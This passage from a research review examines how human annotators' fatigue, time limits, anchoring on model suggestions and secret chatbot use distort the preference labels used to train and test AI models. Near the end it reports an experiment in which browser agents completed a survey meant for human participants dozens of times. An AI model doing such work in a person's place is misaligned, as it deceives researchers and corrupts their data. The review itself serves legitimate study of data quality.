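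The drift-diffusion model suggests that more time could make such mistakes worse. If a wrong answer looks better than the right one, the evidence moves in the wrong direction and m is negative. With m at −0.5, an annotator is right 27% of the time at a threshold of 1 and only 12% at a threshold of 2. Thinking longer about a misleading impression makes her more certain of it. Extra time helps only if she uses it to look for new evidence, for example by running the program or checking a quotation.

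### The time limits contractors work under

Comparing long answers carefully takes time. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult prompt. Also marking the passages they liked and disliked raised this to only 455 seconds, presumably because most of the work was reading. *Contextualized Evaluations* allotted seven minutes, almost the same time as these annotators needed.

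Many contractors say they get too little time. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by a technology workers' union and an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. More than half of those whose employers set an average estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. About two-thirds of all respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% received pay for time without tasks, so many may have felt pressure to do as much as possible while work was available. The survey recorded workers' opinions of the time estimates, but didn't measure how many labels were wrong because of them.

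If every pair has the same time limit, annotators are most rushed when the answers are long. But people also skim long texts when they set their own pace. *Hear Me Out* (2023) cites a study in which people judging whether documents were relevant to a search took about 10 seconds for 100 words and 25 seconds for 1,000. Reading 1,000 words in 25 seconds means reading 2,400 words a minute, which is far too fast to read every word. Skimming may be enough to judge relevance, but an annotator who skims would miss a false date in the eighth paragraph.

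### Evidence of fatigue

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labeled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The students worked through seven batches of 500 over about ten weeks. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches.

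The students also more often gave consecutive tweets the same label as the work went on. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 tweets during training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the students were labeling without much thought.

The length of runs also depends on the mix of tweets. In the final dataset, about 15% of tweets were positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If tweets with this mix arrived in random order, a careful annotator's runs would average about 1.6 tweets. With 5% positive tweets and the rest split evenly between negative and neutral, they would average 1.8. A change in the mix could therefore explain some of the increase, but not why the increase was clearer for two of the students, since all three labeled the same tweets.

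The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labeled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 on the 901 tweets that all three labeled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 on those they labeled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time have similar energy and interpret borderline cases in similar ways. A simpler possibility is that the students sometimes sat together and discussed the tweets, since three people working separately would rarely stay within a minute of each other for 901 tweets. If they discussed them, the early agreement was inflated and the later decline looks worse than it was.

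The fifth batch also fell at the end of a quarter, when students had tests and assignments due, and the last batch overlapped with preparation for the end of the semester. The students may have been tired or distracted because of their courses rather than the labeling.

Speed didn't predict agreement. The students' biggest gain in speed came between the first two batches, when agreement was stable, and they spent similar times on tweets they agreed and disagreed about. Haste could still have caused some disagreements, because both quick, careless decisions and slow decisions about difficult tweets can lead to disagreement, and the short and long times could cancel out in the averages.

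### Evidence of stable quality

A much larger study found almost no decline. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, analyzed nine million annotations that MTurk workers made over three to nine months. Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy went from 97.9% to 96.6% for describing images, from 88.4% to 87.5% for writing questions and answers about images, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking other workers' answers. However, by the researchers' measure, about 7% of workers describing images and 2% of those writing questions settled into writing generic sentences that fit almost any image.

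These results cover whole periods of work, not single sessions, so someone who made more mistakes every evening and recovered by morning would look stable over three months. The workers could also stop whenever they were tired, and the figures leave out those who gave up early. Katya, the Mercor contractor who feared losing her project, had much less freedom to stop. The workers' tasks were easier than hers too, as checking an answer about an image took about four seconds.

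Hata and colleagues then ran an experiment to see whether workers do only as much as they must. They randomly assigned 1,134 workers to a strict or a lenient standard. To have their work accepted, workers had to label 96% of hidden test items correctly under the strict standard and 70% under the lenient one. Some workers could see their score and the standard, and others could not. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups. Of the 267 workers who could see the strict standard, 200 stopped after falling below it, without adjusting how they worked.

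This counts against the simple prediction that pay per task makes people hurry as much as the buyer allows. However, the researchers designed the test items to be obvious. One paired the description "a very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress. According to the drift-diffusion model, people who halve their threshold still get nearly all such items right. The experiment shows that workers didn't start clicking at random when they could have, but some may have taken less care with difficult items.

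Quality was stable enough that a worker's accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of tasks with an average error of 3.4 points. Predicting with the average of all workers gave an error of 6.9 points. A developer who sees a dataset's quality fall should therefore also check whether the workers have changed.

### Practice, changing standards and item order

Tired annotators can be slower or faster than rested ones. Suppose the annotator with m = 0.5 and a threshold of 2 gets tired. If she keeps the same threshold but gathers evidence half as fast, her accuracy falls from 88% to 73% and her mean time rises from 3.05 to 3.70 units. If she instead halves her threshold because she wants to finish, her accuracy also falls to 73%, but her mean time falls to 0.92 units.

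Practice can make people faster without making them less accurate. In Hata and colleagues' study, workers who checked answers went from 4.5 to 3.4 seconds per item while their accuracy held steady. A manager who treats every increase in speed as carelessness would therefore penalize workers for gaining experience.

Annotators' standards can also change while their care stays the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes between unchanged models. Voters could pick a winner, declare a tie or say that both answers were bad. For the same two models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and individual voters also chose that option more often over time. In the 14 pairs with the most data in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

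Fatigue is unlikely to explain why voters became harsher. Tired voters would pick the stronger model less often, but its share of wins showed no trend in 2024. People who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues identified voters by network address, so some "individual voters" may have been several people, but that can't explain why newcomers were harsher. They conclude that people's expectations rose as AI improved. Comparisons were affected much less than absolute judgments. Falling ratings during a long project may therefore reflect higher expectations.

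The order of items can also affect judgments. *Hear Me Out* cites a study in which people who saw irrelevant documents first gave higher relevance scores overall than people who saw relevant ones first.

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people label tweets for hate speech and offensive language, randomly assigning each person to one of five task layouts. In two layouts, people answered one question for up to 50 tweets, then answered the other question for the same tweets. They marked 59.0% of tweets as offensive when the offensive-language question came first and 54.4% when it came second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%.

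Models that predicted offensive language also did worse when tested on labels from the second round. Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as a possible reason. But they saw no similar pattern for hate speech, and by the second round people had already judged every tweet on the other question. The experiment shows that order affects labels, but it can't separate the effect of tiredness from that of the earlier question.

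The table gives the pattern to expect from each cause.

| Cause | Time per pair | Accuracy on pairs with a known better answer | After a rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Shorter or longer | Falls | Should recover |
| Practice | Shorter | Stays the same or rises | Little change |
| Changing standards | No fixed pattern | Stays about the same, while ratings shift | Little change |
| Item order | No fixed pattern | Depends on what came earlier | Little change |

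When no answer is known to be better, a developer can look for fatigue by repeating pairs and counting contradictions, but needs to know how often rested people contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. Ignoring ties, we would expect this rate if everyone had an 80% chance of picking their usual answer each time. An annotator who contradicts herself on a third of repeated pairs at the end of a shift may therefore have been just as inconsistent that morning. A rise in contradictions between the start and end of sessions would be evidence of fatigue.

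### A hypothesis about strained annotators

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that annotators under sustained strain come to favor answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate the user unconditionally and delay any advice. Strained annotators would share this error, whereas ordinary fatigue would mostly add independent errors.

They describe two ways it might happen. Distressing prompts in the preference task itself could affect annotators, in which case their choices should drift as such prompts accumulate during a session. Or annotators could carry over strain from other jobs, such as labeling violent material, in which case the effect would depend on their earlier assignments.

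The most direct of their five predictions is that annotators' preference for validating answers grows the longer they are exposed to distressing content. Only companies with records of individual annotators could test this. Other predictions are about the trained models, which should be most comforting on prompts about distress or loneliness and close to normal on neutral questions. That pattern would be weak evidence, because a developer may have deliberately trained its model to be warm with distressed users.

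Nobody has tested the hypothesis on preference annotators. The public evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling. The hypothesis would be less plausible if annotators' choices stayed stable over time after researchers adjusted for topic, model version and instructions.

### Methods that treat fast answers as strong preferences

An annotator's choice shows which answer she prefers, but not how strongly. In the drift-diffusion model, her response time partly indicates that strength. With a threshold of 1, she is right 98% of the time when the drift rate m is 2 and almost 100% when m is 4. The two cases are hard to tell apart from her choices, but her mean decision time falls by about half, from 0.48 to 0.25 units.

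*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* turns this into an estimate. It counts a choice of one option as +1 and of the other as −1, and uses the relation

m / a = mean choice / mean decision time

For the careful annotator with m = 0.5 and a = 2, the mean choice is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. Dividing this by the mean response time, 3.05, gives 0.25, which is m / a. In simulations based on three datasets of real choices and response times, using response times as well as choices made it easier to identify the option a person liked best.

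Several later papers build on this idea:

- Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extend it to neural reward models and test it on preferences between images.
- *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to recover the average preference of annotators who differ from one another, even when the data contain few comparisons per person.
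- Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use them to infer a new person's preferences from a few examples. They prove that a simple transformer, the type of network behind language models, can't always do this from choices alone, however many examples it gets.
- Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, rank each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and train the reward model to give the faster ones larger margins. With simulated response times, their method needed 61–83% of the data to match an ordinary reward model.

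All of these methods assume that a fast answer indicates a strong preference, but it can also come from an annotator in a hurry. If the annotator in the example lowers her threshold to 1, her mean choice is 0.46 and her mean time is 0.92, so the estimate doubles to 0.5 although her preference hasn't changed. The formula measures m divided by a, so it can't separate a strong preference from a low threshold.

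Kaufmann and colleagues rank each annotator's answers by speed separately, so that fast people aren't compared with slow people. This doesn't help if an annotator reads some pairs and clicks randomly on others. Her random clicks are her fastest answers, so they rank highest and the reward model treats them as her strongest preferences. Ranking within each session as well would help if she hurries only on some days, but not if she hurries through part of every session.

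Averages over many people are less vulnerable to random clicks. Suppose that 30% of annotators click at random after 0.2 units and the rest are careful. The estimate falls only from 0.25 to 0.24, because the random clicks lower the mean choice and the mean time by nearly the same proportion. Quick habits distort the estimate more. If careful annotators find two answers equally good and the other 30% instantly choose the longer one, the longer answer's margin is 0.62 from choices alone and 0.84 when response times are included.

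Reading time is another difficulty. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat the time needed to view two images as constant, but that the time needed to read a text can vary with its properties. If an annotator reads for 90 seconds and decides in five, the total depends mostly on the length of the answers. A method that doesn't adjust for reading time will misclassify easy choices between long answers as difficult ones.

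The link between speed and preference may also be too weak to use. In Abdulmumin and colleagues' data, students took nearly as long on tweets they agreed about as on tweets they disagreed about, so response times were little help in identifying clear tweets. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* names crowdworkers' varying focus as a limitation and suggests using eye tracking to filter out unreliable times. Until someone shows that these methods work with paid annotators comparing long texts, response times are safer as a sign of possible carelessness than as a measure of preference.

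### Breaks, session limits and random order

There is little evidence for any particular break schedule or session limit. The workers in Hata and colleagues' study chose their own breaks and had at least an hour for tasks that took three or four minutes. Their steady accuracy suggests that letting people stop when they want protects quality, but the study had no comparison group of workers who couldn't. Hata and colleagues cite research showing that people misjudge how much rest they need and may perform worse after a break that was too short, so voluntary breaks may not be enough during long shifts.

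*Contextualized Evaluations* limited each person to three examples, which leaves little time for fatigue to build up. But this meant the researchers needed 1,085 participants, who had to complete a training task first. A vendor with a small group of medical specialists couldn't work this way.

Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend having all annotators complete a batch within a set period and watching for longer runs of identical labels, but they haven't tested either measure. A shared deadline may also increase time pressure, and agreement could rise simply because people working at the same time talk to each other.

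A developer could find a suitable limit on session length by randomly assigning annotators to sessions of one, two or four hours. If some annotators see a set of pairs at the start of their sessions and others see the same pairs at the end, a fall in accuracy can't come from harder pairs. The test should include close pairs, since tired annotators may still get the obvious ones right.

Showing each annotator the pairs in a different random order takes little effort and limits the damage from fatigue. Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time for most of a session and 65% of the time in the last fifth. If everyone sees the same order, every annotator is only 65% accurate on the same last fifth of the pairs. With random orders, accuracy averages about 77% on every pair. Random order also makes fatigue easier to detect, because a pair's position is unrelated to its content. Annotators still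 get tired, though, and if they start choosing the longer answer when tired, random order spreads that bias across all the pairs without removing it.

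## Annotators who follow a model's suggestion

Some developers try to save annotators time by showing them a model's label, score or critique to check. Annotators then agree with the model more often than they would on their own. Their labels can become more accurate if the model is good, but many annotators may repeat the model's mistakes. A developer who tests the model against these labels will overestimate how good it is. Unlike annotators who copy answers from a chatbot, these annotators are doing what the developer asked.

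### Three reasons for agreeing

The suggestion may be informative. Suppose an annotator judges whether statements are true and is right 70% of the time on her own. A model is right 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to hers. When they disagree, the chance that the model is right is

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.79

so she should usually change her answer. If the model were right only 60% of the time, the chance would be 39% and she should keep her own. On a question of taste, the model may predict what other people would prefer, but the developer wanted to know what she prefers.

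The suggestion may also anchor her judgment, moving it further than the information justifies. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes how this can happen. An annotator first decides whether the suggested label is correct, and considers other labels only if it isn't. She can therefore keep a label that is acceptable but not the best, even if she reads carefully.

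Finally, accepting a suggestion may simply save work, because one click replaces a search through the text or a list of labels.

A high rate of agreement doesn't show why annotators accept a model's suggestions. A developer can learn more from the items where the suggestion is wrong. If annotators do worse on those items than people who saw no suggestion, they are relying on the suggestions too much. If they accept more suggestions when rejecting one takes extra work, some of them are saving effort.

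### Experiments with and without suggestions

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people on Prolific make more than 7,000 annotations of quotations from community discussions. In the main experiment, people read 200 quotations about health and vaccination in New York and chose from 20 labels. Five people labeled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. One group saw no suggestions. The others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or already highlighted on the form.

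| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per quotation | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

Naming AI as the source of the suggestions made little difference. The suggestions also changed which labels were common. Annotators without suggestions applied "Basing decisions on data" to four quotations, while those who saw GPT-4's labels as plain text applied it to 19. A health department could draw quite different conclusions from the two sets of labels.

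People who saw suggestions felt more confident but weren't faster, perhaps because of the extra time needed to rate the suggestions. They did about as well as the others on questions that tested whether they understood the task, so there is little sign that they stopped reading. It is harder to tell whether the suggestions anchored them or reminded them of labels they would have overlooked, because the study had no independent set of correct labels and people without suggestions often disagreed with each other.

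An earlier study found a similar shift among experts. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, asked four policy experts to assign topics to interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labeled one transcript with GPT-4's suggestions and another without. With the suggestions, their chance-corrected agreement with the model was 71.5%, up from 43.9%, and their average speed was 225 words per minute, up from 96.

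Individual experts varied widely around those averages. The speed figures cover only three experts, because the fourth was interrupted. One went from 110 to 130 words per minute, and another from 87 to 330. Saving time doesn't always go with following the model. The expert who sped up most produced annotations that were hardly more similar to the model's with suggestions (62%) than without (60%), although the two transcripts may have differed in difficulty.

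*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller shift among trained assessors, who judged whether a cited passage supported a sentence. The assessors matched GPT-4o on 56% of items when they worked from scratch and on 72% when they saw its label. The two conditions covered different topics, so the label may not explain the whole difference. Assessors who saw the labels still disagreed with some of them, and chose "no support" for 31% of those items, compared with GPT-4o's 19%.

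Some of the shift toward GPT-4o may have been an improvement. An independent judge who reassessed 537 items agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original assessors, though not strongly with either.

### Experiments with wrong suggestions

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) planted errors to see who would catch them. They asked 2,784 people on Prolific to check figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions against tables from the companies' reports. The researchers wrote the "AI" suggestions themselves. They analyzed each person's answers to seven suggestions, four of which were wrong.

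Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than those who only had to click "incorrect", which suggests that some were avoiding the extra work. They missed more errors but rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66%).

The kind of error mattered much more. People caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of errors they could recognize only by applying the task's definitions. Since everyone saw suggestions, the study can't show how many of these mistakes people would have made on their own.

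People with a favorable view of AI missed more errors, and skeptics were more accurate overall. But skeptics had an advantage because most suggestions were wrong. They also rejected more correct suggestions, which would lower their accuracy more if the model were usually right.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared different kinds of help for people checking the accuracy of sentences from a chatbot's answers. People did this with or without output from an AI fact-checker. The table covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

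| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71% | 61% | 67% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 70% |

The 45% is an estimate based on the other figures in its row. By that estimate, people who saw a wrong verdict with its reasoning did about 16 points worse than people who had no help. Evidence without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong.

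If the accuracies in each column stayed the same, adding the AI fact-checker's reasoning and verdict to the evidence would beat evidence alone once the fact-checker was right on about 74% of sentences. Developers therefore need to know how accurate their model is on the items annotators will see, which may be the hardest ones.

Bonuses didn't solve the problem in either study. Beck, Eckman and colleagues offered £0.75 to the most accurate 10% of participants, which made no clear difference. Jain and colleagues offered to double people's hourly pay if they were at least 80% accurate. Without help, people who could earn the bonus did better on the sentences the AI had gotten wrong (67% versus 61%). But the AI's wrong reasoning and verdicts still misled people who saw them, and a wish to save work doesn't easily explain that. According to *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), earlier research found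 that performance pay raises quality only on tasks where more effort improves the result.

### Higher agreement can hide shared errors

Suggestions can make each annotator more accurate while making the majority vote worse. For example, if five annotators are each independently wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions, their majority vote is wrong on 5.8%.

Now suppose the annotators see suggestions that are wrong on 10% of the questions. Each annotator accepts a wrong suggestion 60% of the time and errs 5% of the time when the suggestion is right.

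| | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Each annotator's error rate | 20% | 10.5% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 68% | 87% |
| Error rate of a five-person majority | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Error rate of a 101-person majority | almost 0% | about 10% |

The majority label gets worse because annotators share most of the remaining errors, even though the first two rows look like a clear success. A developer who collects only one label per item would still benefit from the suggestions.

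Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, found that much of the extra agreement between annotators can come directly from the suggestions. Professional translators corrected errors that an AI had marked in translations, then scored each translation. With AI, the correlation between annotators rose from 0.33 to 0.67 for scores calculated from the marked errors, and from 0.38 to 0.53 for scores the annotators assigned directly. The smaller increase is better evidence of more consistent judgment, but it isn't fully independent of the AI's marks, since every annotator had seen the same ones.

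### Testing a model against labels it influenced

In circular evaluation, a developer tests a model against labels that the model helped to produce. Suppose model A suggests yes-or-no labels and is right 70% of the time. Annotators accept all of its correct suggestions and half of its wrong ones, so model A matches 70 + 15 = 85% of the final labels. Model B is right 75% of the time, but its errors are unrelated to A's, so it matches only 67.5% of the labels and scores well below A despite being more accurate.

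Schroeder and colleagues measured this inflation with the F1 score, which combines how many of a model's labels are correct with how many of the correct labels it finds, and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who saw no suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. In Choi and colleagues' study, the share of GPT-4's topics that counted as correct rose from 44% to 71%. The models hadn't changed, but some of these increases may reflect better labels if the suggestions reminded people of ones they had missed.

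The problem extends to other systems built on the same model. Zouhar and colleagues used GPT-4 to mark errors, and their method ranked GPT-4's translations first. They saw this as a sign of bias and proposed using two different models instead. *Judging the Judges* (2025) describes a similar pattern without any annotators, in which a search system related to the automatic judge scored consistently higher with that judge's labels than with human ones.

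Using a different model for suggestions may only partly help, because models can share errors. Schroeder and colleagues found that Llama's labels matched GPT-4's better (0.62) than either model's labels matched those of people who worked without suggestions.

### When the gains are real

One argument for showing annotators suggestions is that they can improve both accuracy and agreement. Beck, Lee and colleagues asked 21 students to classify German tweets about Covid-19 measures. On test tweets that experts had already labeled, students without suggestions were 71% accurate, while the two groups with suggestions were 83% and 91% accurate. Agreement between students, corrected for chance, was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.65 and 0.78 in the two groups with them.

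These students rejected more than a quarter of the suggestions, and in one group they corrected 99 that wrongly labelled an unrelated tweet as a comment on government measures. One student accepted nearly every suggestion, in less than a second each, and the researchers removed that student's labels.

However, the test tweets came from the same 200 tweets that the researchers had used to develop the suggestion model. The model's suggestions were right on 94–97% of them, but on only 68% of tweets kept out of training in a separate test, slightly worse than the students did without help. The students did benefit from very accurate suggestions, but the gain on new tweets would probably be much smaller.

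A gain in accuracy is convincing if the developer measures it on new items, against correct answers that the suggestions didn't influence. Higher agreement is also convincing if it comes from annotators being right more often. The developer can check this by looking separately at items where the suggestion was wrong, since more agreement there usually means more shared errors. Questions of taste have no correct answer to check against, and more agreement may mean that the developer has lost real differences of opinion.

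Time per marked error can overstate how much time a model's suggestions save. Zouhar and colleagues report that it fell from 71 to 31 seconds, but the AI had supplied most of the marks, and there were over three times as many as before. The time per passage fell only from 58 to 52 seconds.

A developer who pays people to review a model's labels may also gain little from the review. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), assessors were told which grade the model had given each group of search results before they reviewed it. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports that this kind of review had no "obvious tangible benefits" over using the model's labels unchanged.

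### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What the developer gets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the suggestion | An independent label and a record of any change | Little or no time saved |
| Unassisted control group | An estimate of how far suggestions shift the labels | Extra labels at full price |
| Planted wrong suggestions | The share of planted errors that annotators catch | Work on items with known answers |
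| Evidence without a verdict | Help with less pressure to agree | A search tool and more reading |

Labels used to test a model need the most protection, so annotators should make them without suggestions or before seeing any. For training data, a developer may reasonably use suggestions if a comparison with a control group shows that they improve accuracy.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026) used the judge-first method to label what texts reveal about their speakers. Annotators saw the model's labels only after recording their own. The model still helped by catching omissions. For example, the annotators had missed a clue that a speaker was vegetarian, a remark in Italian that a dish didn't look vegetarian. The developer should keep both the first and the revised answers, because the revised ones are no longer independent. Jain and colleagues cite research in which requiring a first decision reduced over-reliance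 on AI. Annotators might rush that decision if they know help is coming, so the first answers need checking too.

A control group can be fairly small, because about 400 labels from different people are enough to estimate the rate of agreement with the model to within about 5 percentage points. At $1.75 per judgment, the rate in *Contextualized Evaluations*, 400 labels would cost $700 before fees. The developer should assign items to the two groups at random, to avoid the difference in topics that complicates Thakur and colleagues' comparison.

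Planted errors take up more of the annotators' time. Zouhar and colleagues included 12 corrupted translations per 100 passages and made sure the AI didn't mark the corruption. Annotators with AI help marked it 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those without. But the annotators with help scored the corrupted version below the original less often (76%, compared with 86%), so it isn't clear which group was more alert.

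Seeing the AI miss an obvious error also made annotators more cautious. They kept 84% of its marks just before a planted error and 73% just after. This caution is useful if the AI makes many mistakes, but wasteful if it is nearly always right. Twelve planted errors are too few to judge one annotator. If she catches about 70% of them, her true rate could plausibly be below 50% or above 90%. The planted errors should include difficult ones, because people who catch a wrong digit may still miss a misapplied definition.

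Showing annotators evidence without a verdict works best for factual questions, since a quotation can't settle which of two jokes is funnier. The benefit may also fade. In a later round of Jain and colleagues' experiments, the same pool of people had become more accurate on their own, and evidence no longer helped them. When they were also shown verdicts and confidence scores, they were less accurate than with no help. A developer would therefore have to repeat the comparison as annotators gain experience.

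Another option is to show two conflicting suggestions, so that annotators can't simply accept one. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) does this for historical documents, sending people only the cases where two models disagree. This saves work, but errors the models share can go unnoticed. Jain and colleagues also tried showing opposing arguments from their fact-checker. People didn't rely on it too much, but they were no more accurate than without help, perhaps because they ignored the long text.

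## Annotators who let a chatbot do the work

In September 2026, Cox reported for the news site 404 Media that contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Unlike annotators who see suggestions from the developer, these contractors used AI against the rules, so the developer couldn't tell which judgments came from a person.

### The 2026 dismissals

Cox interviewed three contractors and obtained internal documents, one of which mentioned projects with more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the three said people had been dismissed for using AI, and one said it happened "all the time". One contractor admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They told Cox they "just needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the job. This sounds like low motivation rather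 than a plan to influence a model.

Some contractors review other annotators' work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation like too many em dashes, and very fast completion. Their instructions forbid detection software as unreliable and tell them to judge the overall pattern. Reviewers must not tell annotators why they suspect them, since that would make AI use easier to hide. This also makes it hard for a wrongly accused annotator to respond.

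Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, said its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects. It said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule. OpenAI declined to comment, according to Cox.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) doesn't say how many people lost their jobs or how many preference labels they had copied. Most of the warning signs, such as punctuation, appear only in written work like a critique of an answer, and not in a bare choice between two answers. The article adds that the evidence does not show model collapse at OpenAI. Model collapse is the decline in quality that can follow when developers train models on model-written text.

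A fourth contractor told Cox that they either chose answers at random or picked the worst one to sabotage the training, which makes them careless on some pairs and strategic on others.

### How common chatbot copying is

In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of chatbot use among crowd workers. They paid 44 MTurk workers $1 per summary to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words. To detect AI use, they trained a classifier on summaries from ChatGPT and summaries that people had written for a 2019 study.

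The classifier rated 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be AI-written. When the researchers required 98% confidence, the number fell to 15 (33%). The often-quoted range of 33–46% therefore comes from two cutoffs and leaves out sampling error. With so few summaries, the 95% confidence intervals for the two figures together span 20% to 61%.

| Date and platform | Task | Estimated AI use | Evidence |
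|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023, MTurk | Summaries | 33–46% | Classifier |
| July 2023, Prolific | Summaries | 33–35% | Classifier |
| Summer 2025, MTurk | Survey with written answers | 84% | Pasting and admissions |
| Summer 2025, Prolific | Survey with written answers | 8% | Pasting and admissions |

The second row comes from *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), which gave the summarizing task to 168 people. The last two rows come from *A Penny for Your Prompts*, which counted anyone who seemed to have used AI for at least one written answer, even if only to correct the grammar. The 84% may reflect something unusual about MTurk. About 41% of participants there had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordination, compared with none on Prolific.

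Other recent estimates fall in between. *A Penny for Your Prompts* cites a survey in which 34% of participants reported using a language model and a study that attributed about 30% of written answers to AI.

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) asked researchers instead of workers. Of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed at least some AI use. This doesn't show how many workers used it.

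### Why rates for writing don't apply to comparisons

All these estimates are for tasks that involve writing, where a chatbot can replace several minutes of work. Comparing two short answers is much quicker. Pasting the prompt and both answers into a chatbot might take 20 seconds, while a random click takes two. Someone who only wants to finish quickly has little reason to use a chatbot unless the developer checks accuracy and removes people who click at random. Stricter checks could therefore lead some of those people to copy a chatbot's choices instead.

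The same person may also use a chatbot for writing but not for multiple-choice questions. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, 67% of suspected AI users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others. The gap is hard to interpret, because 41 of the 46 suspected users came from MTurk and nearly all the others came from Prolific. But all three chatbots the researchers tried got the question right, so the 15 suspected users who got it wrong had probably answered it themselves, without much care.

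Annotators who must explain their choices could get the choice, the explanation or both from a chatbot. An annotator might read both answers, pick one and have a chatbot write the explanation. The text would then look AI-written even though the preference is genuine.

Browser agents, AI systems that can operate websites, could make copying a chatbot's choices as easy as copying its text. In February 2026, the researchers tested three agents on their survey 90 times each. Claude completed the survey 35 times and Perplexity 28 times, while Gemini refused every time because the survey was meant for people. The researchers had found no sign that participants used such agents in 2025, so newer data could be quite different.

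### Attempts to prevent it

In their second Prolific experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues randomly assigned 720 people to nine versions of the summarizing task. The table shows the estimated share of AI-written summaries.

| Request | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 22% | 24% |
| "In your own words" | 29% | 20% | 19% |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24% | 16% | 16% |

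A direct request combined with an obstacle cut AI use by almost half. Asking people to use their own words had little effect without an obstacle. Admissions were unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 people with the clearest signs of AI use admitted it.

Disabling copying and pasting can backfire. When *A Penny for Your Prompts* did so on MTurk, its estimate of AI use fell from 84% to at least 27.5%, but 29% of participants gave irrelevant answers or just "yes" or "no" to open questions. Some people had apparently replaced a chatbot's answers with careless ones. The study also lost its best evidence of AI use, a record of what people pasted. It recommends leaving pasting enabled and recording it.

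They also recommend asking people not to use AI, although they have little evidence that this works on people. On Prolific, the number of suspected AI users fell from four in 50 to none, which could be chance. The request worked on some browser agents. With the request included, Claude refused all 30 attempts and Perplexity completed only seven.

A developer collecting comparisons can record whether annotators copy the prompt and answers from the page. This would detect the simplest way of passing the task to a chatbot, but not photographing the screen with a phone. Requiring annotators to record their screens would catch more, but it would be a considerable intrusion on their privacy.

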